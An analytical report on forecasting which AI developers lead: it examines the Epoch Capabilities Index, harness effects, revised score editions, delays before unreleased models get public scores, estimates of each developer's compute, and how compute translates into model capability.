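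Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July, fits this estimate. It scored 157.3, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first closed model to pass, 4.4 months earlier. At release, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind the best closed model, while Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 points. The gap was smaller, despite a similar lag in months, because the best closed score had risen by less than a point since late April.

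The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The index may also understate the overall lag. Epoch AI cites some evidence that the developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* found longer lags on private tests, which is consistent with that.

### Saturated tests

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can't show which of them is better. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years.

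As scores approach 100%, a benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models and makes the frontier look more crowded than it is. Under the ECI's equation, an error of one percentage point in a score near 98% changes the estimated capability about 13 times as much as the same error near 50%. Such errors are common because benchmarks contain faulty questions. If the four best models score between 97% and 99%, their order may depend on which of them happened to match a wrong answer in the key.

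Very hard tests can also hide gaps between developers. Two developers that both score 1% look equal, even if one is about to solve half the questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

Test designers can't entirely avoid a trade-off between range and precision. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a hypothetical test with 1,000 questions. If all the questions are equally hard, the test separates models very well within a narrow range of capability and poorly outside it. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisy. Combining many benchmarks helps if enough of them are still hard for the leading models.

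### Scores that depend on the test software

Testers run a model inside a program, usually called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, controls how much of its earlier work it can see and may let it try again. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and got about 33%, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2%.

The effect is as large with current models. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

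A comparison between developers should use the standard harness, which tests every developer's model the same way. OpenAI's 99.9% better shows what OpenAI can do with its own model, but comparing it with a rival's score from the standard harness would greatly exaggerate OpenAI's lead. The ECI can have the same problem because it includes results from outside sources, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. Some of these results also come from the developers, who have an incentive to publish the flattering ones. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards to limit the bias.

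### Scores that change after the fact

Because Epoch AI keeps refitting the index, a model's score can change years after its release. Most of these shifts are slight, but a small shift up for the leader and a small shift down for a rival can add up. Three editions from 2026, which Epoch AI published with its findings on open-weight models, lead changes and the frontier trend, give these scores for the same two models:

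| Data up to | GPT-5.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 159.4 | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| June 2026 | 161.3 | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| August 2026 | 161.7 | 154.6 | 7.1 | 6.1 |

Google DeepMind was within three months of the leader in the May edition and more than six months behind in the August edition, although neither its model nor the leader's had changed. Anthropic's best model in the May edition, Claude Opus 4.7, went from within three months of the leader to five months behind on the August scores for the same models. The number of developers within three months of the leader in May 2026 is therefore three in the May edition and one in the August edition.

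Even the leader changed. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the June edition and 0.8 points behind in the August edition.

The published intervals aren't enough to judge how much these shifts matter. GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval is 12 points wide in the June edition and 6 points wide in the August edition. Two more months of data are unlikely to halve the uncertainty about one model, so Epoch AI probably changed how it calculates the intervals. Anyone writing a forecast question that depends on the ECI needs to specify which edition counts.

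### Models without a public score

All of this concerns models that somebody has tested and published results for. Epoch AI's June table also has entries with no score, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which is dated 8 May 2026 and marked as unreleased. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, so a well-known restricted model can still be missing from the count.

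Even a test by outsiders doesn't guarantee a public score. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, both Epoch AI and METR tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. According to the same page, Anthropic's own version of the ECI relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A forecaster therefore can't use them to replace missing public scores.

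The delay between the end of a model's training and its first public score is rarely known. For some models, though, the date of an earlier event is known, such as an announcement or a test by outsiders. The delay was at least as long as the time from that event to the first public score or general access. Four of the following cases use the two sets of dates in Epoch AI's table. The dates for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize and from a Reuters report on OpenAI's warning about the unreleased model's cyber abilities. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and added it to its public chart on 8 May.

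| Model | Earliest trace | Public score or access | Minimum delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 September 2025 | 24 September 2025 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | by 31 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 38 |
| Grok-3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 49 |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |

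These six are cases where a gap happened to be visible, not a random sample. Most models have the same date in both columns of Epoch AI's table because their developers announced and released them together. Those models may also have had delays that nobody outside the developers saw.

Release delays can distort the record of which developer leads. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March 2025 with a score of 144.6. But OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December, and o3 scored 147.1 when it came out in April. If the December version was already that good, OpenAI had a better model than Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout the 16 days when Google DeepMind led among released models.

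### Correcting a count for late reports

Epidemiologists have the same problem with case counts. Some people who fell ill this week won't be counted until next week or later, so the latest figures make an epidemic look as if it is slowing down. Epidemiologists usually correct for this using past delays. If 40% of cases are normally reported within a week, they take the number reported so far for people who fell ill a week ago and divide it by 0.4.

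In symbols, let F(d) be the fraction of models that have a public score within d days of completion, and n the number of models completed d days ago that have one now. The estimated true number is

N = n / F(d)

The six delays above give a rough F. One of the six was over within 15 days, four within 45 days and five within 75 days. Now suppose that ten recent models have public scores, with these invented completion dates:

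| Completed | Models with a public score | F at the middle of the period | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61–90 days ago | 5 | 5/6 | 6 |
| 31–60 days ago | 4 | 4/6 | 6 |
| 0–30 days ago | 1 | 1/6 | 6 |

The corrected figures show developers producing a steady six new models a month. That count includes eight models that do not yet appear in published tests. Without the correction, developers would seem to have almost stopped producing new models.

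The method has two problems to correct before anyone applies it to AI models. First, the list of past delays leaves out models that are still waiting, which tend to have the longest delays. Of the three internal Anthropic models that completed training between July and October 2026, the earliest had waited about three months or more by early November. Adding it as a seventh case, with a delay of more than 75 days, changes the fractions to 5/7, 4/7 and 1/7 and raises the corrected total from 18 to 21. Second, the figure for the latest month is extremely fragile because it multiplies a single model by six or seven.

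A more serious difference is that developers choose their delays, whereas patients' delays depend little on what anyone wants. A developer may hold back a model because it is unusually capable, and some models never come out. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. When developers are worried about what their models can do, estimates based on delays from less worried years will therefore understate the number of hidden models.

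For a count of developers, the quality of hidden models matters more than their number. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a one-month delay hides about 1.2 points of progress. A delay as long as o3's hides 4.5 points, which is more than the three-month margin of 3.5 points.

### Why the gap between developers has no bound

A public score sets a minimum for a developer. If Anthropic has released a model with a score of 162, Anthropic can build at least a 162 model, and it may have something better. (This assumes that the score is sound. A developer that tunes a model to the benchmarks can get a score above the model's real capability.)

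It's tempting to conclude that the public gap is also a minimum for the real one, but it isn't. Let a and b be the public scores of two developers, and let u_A and u_B be the unpublished progress of each, which is zero or more. Then

real gap = (a − b) + (u_A − u_B)

Unpublished progress can make the real gap between two developers larger or smaller than the public one, or reverse it. In the August figures, Anthropic is 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI had 3 points of unpublished progress and Anthropic had none, OpenAI would lead by 2.2 points. If Anthropic had the 3 points and OpenAI had none, Anthropic would lead by 3.8 points, and the three-month count would fall from two to one. If both had 3 points, the gap would still be 0.8.

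A count of frontier developers based on published tests is too low when followers have unpublished models that would put them at the frontier, and too high when the leader has an unpublished model that the others can't match. We can be certain only that there is at least one frontier developer, since some developer must have the best model.

Until 7 April 2026, Meta's best score on the ECI was 133, from the year-old Llama 4 Maverick, which put it 22 months behind the leader. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which scores 152.6 in the August edition and cut the gap to 5 months. Meta had been making progress out of public view while its published score went out of date. A score should therefore be reported with its age, and a forecaster should treat an old score from a developer that is still spending heavily as weak evidence that the developer is behind.

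### Could there be a developer nobody knows about?

Compute totals can't rule out frontier models that published tests miss. About 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute used about 6 million of them. The remaining 10 million, roughly, would be enough for sixteen more developers the size of SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, which had about 0.6 million. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of who uses the remainder.

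Published tests could miss a hidden developer, but that isn't evidence that one exists. A company needs money to train frontier models, which it would usually get by selling access to a model or showing investors results. Both create a public record. A hidden developer would also have to hire experienced researchers without their former colleagues noticing, and keep a very large data centre or cloud contract secret.

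Surprises are much more likely to come from well-known companies. Thinking Machines had no score in Epoch AI's table until July 2026, when its Inkling models put it within a year of the frontier. Microsoft's and Amazon's best scores in the table are 131 and 124, from models released in December 2024, although both companies may have a great deal of compute for newer models. Either could enter the count with a single release, as Meta did. A secret government programme is harder to rule out, because it could train a model without customers or investors and would have no reason to submit it to a public test.

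## Estimating how much compute each developer uses

No developer publishes a full count of the chips it uses, so Epoch AI infers the counts from electricity, spending and the size of parent companies' chip fleets. The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, but the figure for Anthropic depends on what OpenAI told investors about Anthropic, and the figure for Google DeepMind depends on a guess about how Google divides its chips.

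### OpenAI

OpenAI rents its chips from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025 (Friar, 2026).

The amount of compute that 1.9 GW supports depends on which chips it powers. The wattages below come from Epoch AI's models and include each chip's share of server and networking power.

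| Chip | Watts per chip | Speed in H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 (Hopper generation) | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 754 |

OpenAI added about 1,300 megawatts in 2025. That is 0.9 million H100e if all of it powered Hopper chips, or 1.6 million if all of it powered Blackwell chips. OpenAI hasn't published the mix, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales that year, excluding the models Nvidia makes for China. This is reasonable because OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips and rents them on multi-year contracts.

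The assumption needs adjusting for the lag between a chip's sale and its first use, which Epoch AI estimates at half a quarter to two quarters. Nvidia started selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means that more of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Hoppers, and that the same power supported less compute.

Epoch AI runs the whole calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range (a Monte Carlo simulation). Besides the lag, the main inputs are:

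- rounding, which could put the true 2025 figure up to 50 megawatts higher or lower;
- the accuracy of OpenAI's own total, with a factor between 0.9 and 1.2;
- the extra power that networking and other equipment draws, with a factor between 1.0 and 1.35;
- the meaning of "capacity", which is 90% likely to be the power of the computing equipment and 10% likely to be that of the whole building, including cooling.

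If OpenAI meant the whole building, the computing equipment had less power by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval extends further below the median than above it partly because OpenAI may have meant the whole building. The same method gives about 0.10 million for 2023 and 0.38 million for 2024, so compute roughly quadrupled each year while power tripled.

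A separate estimate of OpenAI's compute is based on its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending rose throughout 2025, the annual rate by the end of the year was higher than the year's total, at about $24 billion if growth was smooth and exponential. Dividing the annual rate by the price of an H100e for a year gives the number of H100e. Epoch AI's median from this method is 1.64 million, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e per hour.

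The two medians for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, although one starts from OpenAI's disclosure and the other from press reports. They are not perfectly independent, because the expected answer had some influence on the method. Epoch AI rejected the whole-building reading partly because it gives a "surprisingly low" result of just over a million H100e. The estimates for the end of 2024 agree much less closely, at 0.51 million H100e from spending and 0.38 million from power. As a result, OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power figures but 3.2-fold according to the spending figures, so it is safer to extrapolate from both growth rates.

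### Anthropic

Anthropic had not disclosed its power capacity, so Epoch AI uses a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity.

Epoch AI allows for a larger error in Anthropic's power than in OpenAI's because the Anthropic figure comes from a rival's memo. Its 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 1.44 to 2.29 GW, so the top is 1.6 times the bottom. For Anthropic it runs from 1.0 to 1.9 GW, a factor of 1.9. The low end of Anthropic's interval also covers most of the risk that the memo meant whole-building power.

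Widening the interval accounts for imprecision in the memo but doesn't correct for bias. A company writing to its investors has a reason to make a competitor look small, but Epoch AI centred its interval on the memo's figure. If OpenAI understated Anthropic's capacity by 15%, the true figure was about 1.65 GW and Anthropic had 1.4 million H100e, not 1.2 million. That is within the published interval, but the median would be too low.

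The conversion from power to chips matters less. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 drew about 52% of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt, while the other chips averaged 977. That gives 865 H100e per megawatt overall, so 1,377 megawatts supply 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% would lower the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

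Estimating from spending gives a lower number. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be 0.73 million H100e. This estimate may be lower because Anthropic pays less per unit of compute, since Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* supports this, reporting that the company's later share-sale filing gives a bill of only $2.33 billion for the first half.

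Data center capacity provides another check. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A campus in Mississippi with about 200,000 more probably served Anthropic too. If it did, the 0.73 million estimate would leave only about 60,000 H100e for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic was also renting. The memo is a weak source, but on this evidence its figure is closer to the truth than the one from a simple comparison of cloud bills.

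### Google DeepMind and Meta

For developers inside large companies, the hard part is working out how much of the parent's compute they get. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks 69% was running, or 3.42 million. Google Cloud rents some of this to customers, including Anthropic. The rest runs DeepMind's research, Gemini for consumers, and older businesses such as advertising. DeepMind's fraction of the total is

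f = c × a + (1 − c) × b

where c is Google Cloud's share of the compute, a is the fraction of the Cloud part that DeepMind's models use, and b is DeepMind's fraction of the rest. DeepMind has a stake in the Cloud part because business customers use Gemini there. With Epoch AI's medians,

f = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

and 46% of 3.42 million gives about 1.58 million H100e.

Only c has a firm source, a statement by Google's finance chief that Cloud gets around half. For a, Epoch AI reasons that Gemini's business customers probably used less than a million H100e, because Gemini sold less to businesses than Claude or OpenAI's models did. For b, Epoch AI looks at a line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent, that mostly covers shared AI research. That line came to $16.8 billion in 2025, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, so DeepMind's research budget was probably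 of a similar order.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's compute. That is difficult to reconcile with half going to Google Cloud, because training and consumer Gemini would take up most of the other half, leaving very little for advertising and search. Epoch AI notes the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

The interval for f, DeepMind's share of Google's compute, runs from 32% to 67%. The top of Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind's compute is now 2.5 times the bottom, and it would still be about twice the bottom if Epoch AI knew exactly how many chips Google had running. Better data on chip sales would therefore narrow the interval very little. It would narrow far more if Google disclosed DeepMind's share.

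Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, with 1.72 million running. Its frontier division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares this compute with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates the division's share at about half, with an interval from 33% to 81%, and calls this estimate "pretty rough". Part of the evidence is an off-hand podcast remark that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips in mid-2025.

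Meta said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but its frontier division could still get more than half the chips, because core spending includes things other than AI. Suppose 30% of capital spending had nothing to do with AI, 21% went to AI for recommendations and 49% went to frontier AI. The core business would then account for 51% of capital spending, but frontier AI would get 70% of the AI spending.

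Epoch AI also adds some compute that Meta rents. CoreWeave's accounts give an upper limit on how much Meta spends there. In early 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in quarterly revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the annual payment their contract implies at full size. Rented chips from all suppliers add about 91,000 H100e to the median estimate, and the total for Meta Superintelligence Labs is just under a million H100e.

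### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has described both in public filings. Together they had at least 554,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates a one-in-three chance that part of a further 278,000 was already running, and adds 30,000 to 122,000 for rented and smaller sites.

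The methodology gives a median of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The announcement gives 615,000 and a narrower interval. The difference hardly affects the ranking. The table uses the figures from the announcement, where Epoch AI published all five estimates together.

| Developer | Median, thousand H100e | 90% interval | Top divided by bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
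| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 1.7 | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 2.5 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 2.0 | OpenAI's memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 2.7 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 1.3 | Capacity of known data centres |

### The chance that OpenAI had the most

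OpenAI's median is 10% above Google DeepMind's, and we can use the two intervals to estimate how likely it is that OpenAI had more compute.

Each estimate comes mostly from multiplying uncertain factors, so it is natural to treat the errors as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

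σ = ln(top / bottom) / 3.29

which gives 0.17 for OpenAI and 0.28 for Google DeepMind. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two logarithms has a standard deviation of √(0.17² + 0.28²), or 0.33. The expected difference is ln(1,743 / 1,583), or 0.096. This is 0.29 standard deviations above zero, and a bell curve has about 61% of its area on that side. The chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind is therefore about 0.6. (OpenAI's interval is lopsided, so the lognormal is only an approximation. Fitting each side separately gives 0.59.)

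Under the same assumptions for all five developers, the probability of having had the most compute is 56% for OpenAI, 36% for Google DeepMind, 4% for Anthropic, 3% for Meta and almost zero for SpaceXAI. The probability that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind led is 93%, so a forecaster can be much more confident that one of them led than about which one did.

Independence is a questionable assumption. Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals may overlap even when their order is fairly clear, because some of the uncertainty raises or lowers both figures together. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the standard deviation of the difference becomes

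√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The compute estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic probably share some errors. Both power figures come from OpenAI, which probably defined capacity the same way in each, and both conversions to compute use Nvidia's sales mix. If the errors are independent, the probability that OpenAI had more compute is 92%. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, it is 97%. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the same correlation raises the probability only from 61% to 65%, because their medians are so close.

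The definition of a developer's compute matters more. Google DeepMind's total includes the compute used to run Gemini for Google Cloud customers, and Anthropic's includes the compute used to run Claude for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own customers. Epoch AI's high estimate is that these chips equal about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Adding that many would raise OpenAI's total to 2.18 million H100e and the probability that it has more compute than Google DeepMind to 0.83. Anyone writing a forecast question about which developer has the most compute therefore has to specify whether such chips count.

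### Ownership and use

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by dividing chip makers' sales among buyers. Nvidia has said that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated each one's share. The analysts' figures stop around the start of 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted them by hand to fit Nvidia's later statements and the buyers' capital spending. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to 13%, because at 11% Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom.

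Epoch AI used this method to estimate that five large companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranked first and third among the five developers by compute use, owned almost none of what they used. Friar describes OpenAI's approach as "partnering rather than owning". Anthropic's approach was still much the same in 2026. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in six months and had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

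A forecast of capability needs to be based on the compute each developer uses, not just what it owns, because developers can also train on rented chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, SpaceX still owned the chips, but SpaceXAI lost the use of about 280,000 H100e and Anthropic gained the same amount. This changed the difference between the two developers' compute by about 560,000 H100e, almost half of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025.

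A developer's total compute use is a broader measure than is ideal for forecasting capability, because it includes the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute, or some 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), for research and training in 2025. No comparable breakdown covers all five developers.

Chip ownership matters when forecasting who could lose compute or suddenly gain more. The initial periods of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*). A forecast for next month can treat those chips as Anthropic's, but one for the end of 2027 has to include some chance that SpaceX wants them back, perhaps for SpaceXAI. Other owners may also have reasons to limit Anthropic's compute. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity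 Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic is struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly see it as a competitor.

Chip owners can also become stronger developers by keeping more of their chips for their own models. Google could more than double DeepMind's compute without buying more chips, if it were willing to give up cloud revenue and take compute away from its other products. Microsoft and Amazon could do something similar, so chip ownership is useful evidence about possible entrants. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which would give it more control over its supply.

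### What rated speed leaves out

H100e figures don't account for a chip's memory capacity, memory bandwidth, or software quality. According to Epoch AI, the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Serving a model to users depends more on moving data through memory, so two fleets with the same H100e can serve quite different numbers of customers.

Differences between chips' rated speed and the useful work they do affect Anthropic's figure more than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's chips are more varied. Trainium2 supplies about 45% of Anthropic's estimated H100e. If those chips did 20% less useful work than expected from their rated speed, Anthropic's effective total would fall by 9%, from 1.19 to 1.08 million H100e. The total could also be higher than estimated, because Anthropic has had years to adapt its software to Trainium, and a well-tuned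 chip can outperform one with a better specification and worse software.

The counts also include available chips that are idle, so a developer whose chips are idle a third of the time has the same H100e as one that runs the same chips constantly.

*Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used a unit based on chips' speed with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI's current unit is based on their speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a chip without that speed-up counts for about half as much in the new unit as in the old one. Joining the two sets of figures would make a fleet of such chips appear to shrink even if nobody had removed any.

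### Errors that sources share

Several articles that give the same number may all rely on one source. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch AI's total, so it can't confirm that total. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Anthropic's data centres, puts the company at 1.4 GW in 2025, the same figure as in OpenAI's memo. The post supports the memo only if its figure doesn't trace back to the memo.

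Suppose n sources have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. Averaging them is then as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Five articles with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1. Five with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.8. A forecaster who traces each number back to where it first appeared will often find that a large pile of coverage comes down to one leaked document.

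Copied estimates can also stay wrong after the original is corrected. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. It had previously inferred the total from Project Rainier. In April, Epoch AI (2026) also removed about 1 million H100e from its ownership total, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Articles that used the earlier figures still contain these errors. A simulation wouldn't necessarily have revealed either error, since it varies the inputs to a method but not the method itself.

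Epoch AI's five estimates also share errors with one another. All except SpaceXAI's depend on Nvidia's sales or on the assumed delay before chips are in use. If installation takes longer than Epoch AI assumes, the other four developers all had less compute than the table shows. This would have little effect on estimated concentration, because a common error mostly cancels out when calculating shares. Reducing the four figures by 15% would lower the HHI only from 2,219 to 2,180.

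## How far compute predicts capability

Most of a developer's chips are not used for the training run that produces its best model. Some serve customers, and most of the rest run experiments. Even with a perfect chip count, a forecaster would therefore need to estimate several other quantities to predict capability, and each of them varies between developers.

### From chips to a model

| Step | Best figures | Basis |
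|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spending that goes to research and development | OpenAI: about 74% in 2024, about half in 2025 | Press reports of company figures |
| Share of that which goes to final training runs | OpenAI 9.6%, Z.ai 12.3%, MiniMax 22.6% | Estimates, using disclosed budgets for Z.ai and MiniMax |
| Efficiency of training methods | Improving perhaps 3- to 60-fold a year | Inferred from test results |
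| Post-training (all training after pretraining) | No reliable trend | Very little public data |

Nobody outside the companies has measured any of these steps directly. Epoch AI inferred the 74% from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended.

The second row comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A final training run is the one that produces the released model. The rest of the research budget pays for trial runs, generating training data and models that never come out. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute budgets when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs cost. OpenAI outspent MiniMax 35 to 1 on research compute, but only about 15 to 1 on final runs. (The periods differ slightly, and the MiniMax figure includes video models.)

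Differences like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer has a million chips, uses half for research and puts 10% of that into final runs. A second has half a million chips, uses three quarters for research and puts 20% of that into final runs. The second puts 1.5 times as much compute into its final runs with half the chips.

### Why a large compute gap is a small capability gap

The usual way to relate the two is

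capability = a + b × log(compute) + d

where compute is the amount used in training, a reflects the general state of methods at the time, b is the value of extra compute, and d is specific to the developer. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of compute adds the same amount. Going from 100 units to 200 adds no more capability than going from 1 to 2.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates b from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and data at several sizes, so the differences in capability should come from compute. Converted to Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) points, the average result is

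difference in points ≈ 4 × ln(ratio of compute)

Twice the compute predicts a gain of 2.8 points, ten times predicts 9 and a hundred times predicts 18. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of about eight months. The slope differs across the three generations, so the estimated gain from a tenfold advantage ranges from 7 to 11 points.

Better methods work like extra compute. If a developer's methods are M times as efficient as its rival's, its d is higher by b × log(M). Methods that are three times as efficient therefore make up for having a third of the compute.

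The best evidence on the size of d comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They fitted a version of this equation to the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for that. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a score from 50% to 69%. Compute explained 32% of the variation among all the models, and the developer's identity explained 14%.

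They find that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This mostly reflects how far the frontier moved over time, so it is weaker support for ranking developers by compute than it seems. By their figures, the top model's training compute rose 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Rivals at the same date differ much less in compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch AI covers.

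The 5,000 is probably too high as well. It relies on a third-party estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's high estimate is 100,000 H100 chips for 165 days, which would give 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every chip ran at its full rated 16-bit speed throughout. Real runs fall well short of that speed. If the true figure were a tenth of the third-party estimate, compute's contribution to the rise in log-odds between the two models would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, out of a total of 2.5. Compute would still be the largest part, and Mertens and colleagues found the same general pattern when they dropped the third-party estimates.

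They also found that some developers get 61 times as much out of their compute as a baseline group of small developers. The developers at that extreme are Nvidia and Microsoft, whose models in the data are mostly small and efficient. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the regression coefficients imply factors between about 5 and 13, so the most efficient of the five is less than three times as efficient as the least. But the same regression on just the 61 large models from major developers implies that xAI is about 50 times as efficient as Meta. A threefold difference in efficiency would roughly offset the compute gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI, while a fiftyfold difference would far exceed it.

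Even a well-measured d wouldn't predict a particular model's capability very well. After allowing for the developer and the date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 is about 13 ECI points better, but it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With GPT-4.5's methods, OpenAI would have needed roughly 28 times as much compute to get the same improvement.

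The difference came from post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, which made post-training a much better use of additional compute. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, instead of spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, a developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

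OpenAI could presumably have made an even better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from rivals. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

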